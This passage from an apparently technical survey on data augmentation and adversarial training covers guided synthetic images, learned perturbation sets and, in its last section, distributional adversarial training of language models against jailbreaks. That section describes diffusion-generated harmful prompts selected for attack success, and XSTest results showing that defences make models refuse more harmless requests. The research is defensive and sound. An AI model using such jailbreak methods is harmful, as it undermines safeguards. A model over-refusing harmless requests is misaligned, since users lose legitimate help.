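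All these methods label each image with the class requested from the generator. These labels become less reliable as the images get harder. As ω increased for the class "African chameleon" in the 2023 study, the images became more unusual and could eventually stop showing a chameleon. Deliberate Practice also lost accuracy when its guidance was too strong, and Askari-Hemmat and colleagues suspect that harmful outliers were the cause.

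Without guidance, generators tend to produce typical cases. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (Zhang, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) studied injury recognition using 362 images from disaster simulations with actors and manikins. It used several generators, including Stable Diffusion and an OpenAI image model, to expand each class to 2,000 training images. None consistently beat AugMix, which combines simple image transformations, across five tasks. Some generators copied training images, some produced impossible anatomy, and some made plausible injuries that were cleaner and easier to classify than real ones.

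Guidance might help with the last of these problems, but Zhang and colleagues did not try it. It also needs a classifier whose uncertainty is informative. When trained on only the real images, their classifiers gave the most common answer every time, so they would probably guide the generator poorly.

Classical augmentation is a strong baseline in other studies too. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, November 2026) tested four kinds of generator with four classifier designs on six datasets. Weak classifiers gained the most. With eight generated images for every real one, a ConvNeXt-V2 network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 41.92% to 66.41%. A ResNet-18, which started at 76.66%, reached at most 77.11%. More images also meant more training steps, and classical augmentation achieved most of the largest gains when it was given the same number of steps.

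When one image was added per real image, whether generated images or transformed copies of real images worked better depended on the classifier. On CIFAR-10, transformed copies raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.85% to 95.11%, whereas images from all four generators lowered it. On CIFAR-100, the ConvNeXt-V2 reached 51.43% with images from the best generator but only 46.55% with transformed copies.

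Kua and Song explain part of this pattern with a bound. Adding a share of generated images can raise the error in proportion to the distance between the real and generated distributions, while the most it can lower the error depends on how far the original classifier is from the best it could be. Generated images can therefore do little to improve an accurate classifier, but they can still make it worse.

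Their generators had no guidance and learned only from the classifier's own training set, so the study does not refute Deliberate Practice, whose generator was pretrained on a huge outside collection. But that pretraining makes it hard to tell how much the generation itself contributes. Kua and Song cite earlier work in which real images retrieved from a generator's pretraining data matched or beat its synthetic ones.

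None of the studies above measured accuracy under attack or combined guidance with adversarial training. Ordinary generated images do improve accuracy under attack when PGD alters them during training, as in the best models on RobustBench, but whether guided images would help more is unknown.

### Searching a learned set of changes

Fog, blur and lighting changes can greatly alter every pixel and still leave the object obvious. No norm ball describes such changes well, because a ball large enough to contain them would also contain images that show something else.

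Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, learn the threat set from examples instead:

1. Collect pairs of images, each with an original x and an altered version of it.
2. Train a conditional variational autoencoder on the pairs. Its encoder compresses the change into a short list of numbers z, and its decoder g rebuilds the altered image from x and z.
3. Fix the decoder's weights, and define the threat set as every image it can produce from x with a small enough z:

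$$S(x)=\{\,g(z,x):\ \|z\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

4. During adversarial training, run PGD on z instead of the pixels, passing the classifier's gradient back through the decoder.

The limit ε now applies to the latent numbers, which are scaled so that typical changes lie near zero. Only the search uses the classifier's loss, so the decoder isn't an adversary network.

Transport maps in latent space, such as those of Cheng and colleagues, can change an image's content because the latent numbers describe the whole image. Here the latent numbers describe only the change, and the decoder always receives the original image as well. The altered image should therefore match its original label more often, though this is not guaranteed.

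Wong and Kolter prove that the threat set of a well-trained autoencoder of this kind contains a close approximation of the real altered images, which matters for adversarial training. They also prove that random draws from this set give those images a reasonably high probability, which matters for ordinary data augmentation.

The experiments tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 12 kinds of corruption, including blur, weather effects and pixelation. The last two columns of the table give accuracy under a latent-space attack with limits of 3.9 and 10.2, which are large enough to cover half and three quarters of the encoded corruptions, respectively.

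| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Attack, ε = 3.9 | Attack, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ ball | 89.7% | 71.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial, learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

Searching for the worst z instead of drawing it at random made almost no difference to ordinary accuracy, but it raised accuracy under the stronger attack by 12 points. Much of the benefit on corrupted images therefore comes from having a good model of the corruptions, and the search helps only against an adversary.

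The method also worked on real lighting. The dataset had a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and the network labelled the material at every point in the picture. Under the strongest lighting attack, adversarial training gave 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for training directly on the photographs. Under the ordinary lighting changes in the test set, training on the photographs did better, at 45.2% compared with 41.7%.

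These tests favour adversarial training because their attacks search the same learned set as the training does. If the decoder can't produce a certain kind of fog, neither the training nor the test will include it. Someone also has to collect the pairs, which is easy for synthetic blur but laborious for lighting.

### Varied prompts for language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a model may still comply when someone rewords or translates a request it would otherwise refuse. Adversarial training can reduce this problem. The efficient versions make small changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or part of a word inside the model, instead of searching for harmful wording.

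*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) argues that searching around each training prompt makes the model robust near those prompts, but that a few hundred prompts cover very little of the language people use. The paper's method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), adds prompts from a diffusion language model. Unlike most language models, which learn only how to continue a text, a diffusion language model learns how whole texts fit together, so it can supply many different prompts that might lead to an unsafe answer.

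Write x for a generated prompt, δ for a change to its embeddings, y for an unsafe answer and r for a refusal. Leaving out some details, DAT solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)\Big]+\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

The inner search makes the unsafe answer more likely and the refusal less likely, and training does the reverse. The last term keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to what they were before.

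DAT never changes the diffusion model's weights, but it selects the generated prompts using a score that depends on the defended model. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that were most effective against that model before its adversarial training.

The tests of DAT used two open models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, and 100 harmful behaviours from a different benchmark. The table gives the share of behaviours for which an attack succeeded, so lower is better. "Other attacks" shows the most successful of four attacks that don't use the diffusion model. CAT is the same kind of embedding training without generated prompts, and MixAT combines embedding changes with attacks on the wording. The last column gives the score on XSTest, where a higher score means the model refuses fewer harmless requests.

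| Model and defence | Diffusion-generated prompts | Other attacks | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, none | 98% | 99% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Llama3-8B, CAT | 88% | 13% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Llama3-8B, MixAT | 77% | 4% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Llama3-8B, DAT | 32% | 8% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 99% | 98% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 92% | 14% | 93% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT | 75% | 5% | 75% | 38.8% |
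| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 14% | 5% | 18% | 46.4% |

DAT has by far the lowest overall attack success rate, but nearly all of its lead comes from the strongest test attack, which draws its prompts with the same method that supplied DAT's training data. The earlier defences were not trained on such prompts, so the comparison resembles testing a PGD-trained classifier with PGD. On the other attacks, DAT is about level with MixAT. The overall result is still informative, because the test behaviours were new and these prompts also transfer well between models, but it probably overstates how much DAT would help against an unfamiliar attack. The main results don't cover translation or simple rewording, even though failures on these motivated the method.

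DAT needs both its generated prompts and its embedding search. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on the generated prompts without the embedding search, diffusion-generated prompts succeeded for only 23% of behaviours, but another attack succeeded for 88%. Adding variety by raising the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of diffusion-generated prompts from 54% to 22%. Variety alone was not enough, since training on the 16 least effective prompts left the model less robust than training on a single effective one.

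Hu and colleagues also prove that the gap between the risk on generated prompts and the risk on real ones is at most 2Mε, where M bounds the loss and ε is the average distance between the two prompt distributions. Nobody can measure that distance for natural language. The theorem also applies to the generator's unfiltered prompts, whereas DAT trains on the most effective 1.6% of them.

DAT preserved general knowledge better than usefulness. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it left Llama3-8B almost unchanged at 63.9% and lowered Qwen2.5-14B from 78.9% to 77.3%. Their scores on XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, fell by about 20 and 28 points. CAT lowered Llama3-8B's XSTest score just as much, so that model's loss seems to come more from this style of adversarial training than from the generated prompts. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT scored eight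 points below CAT on XSTest.
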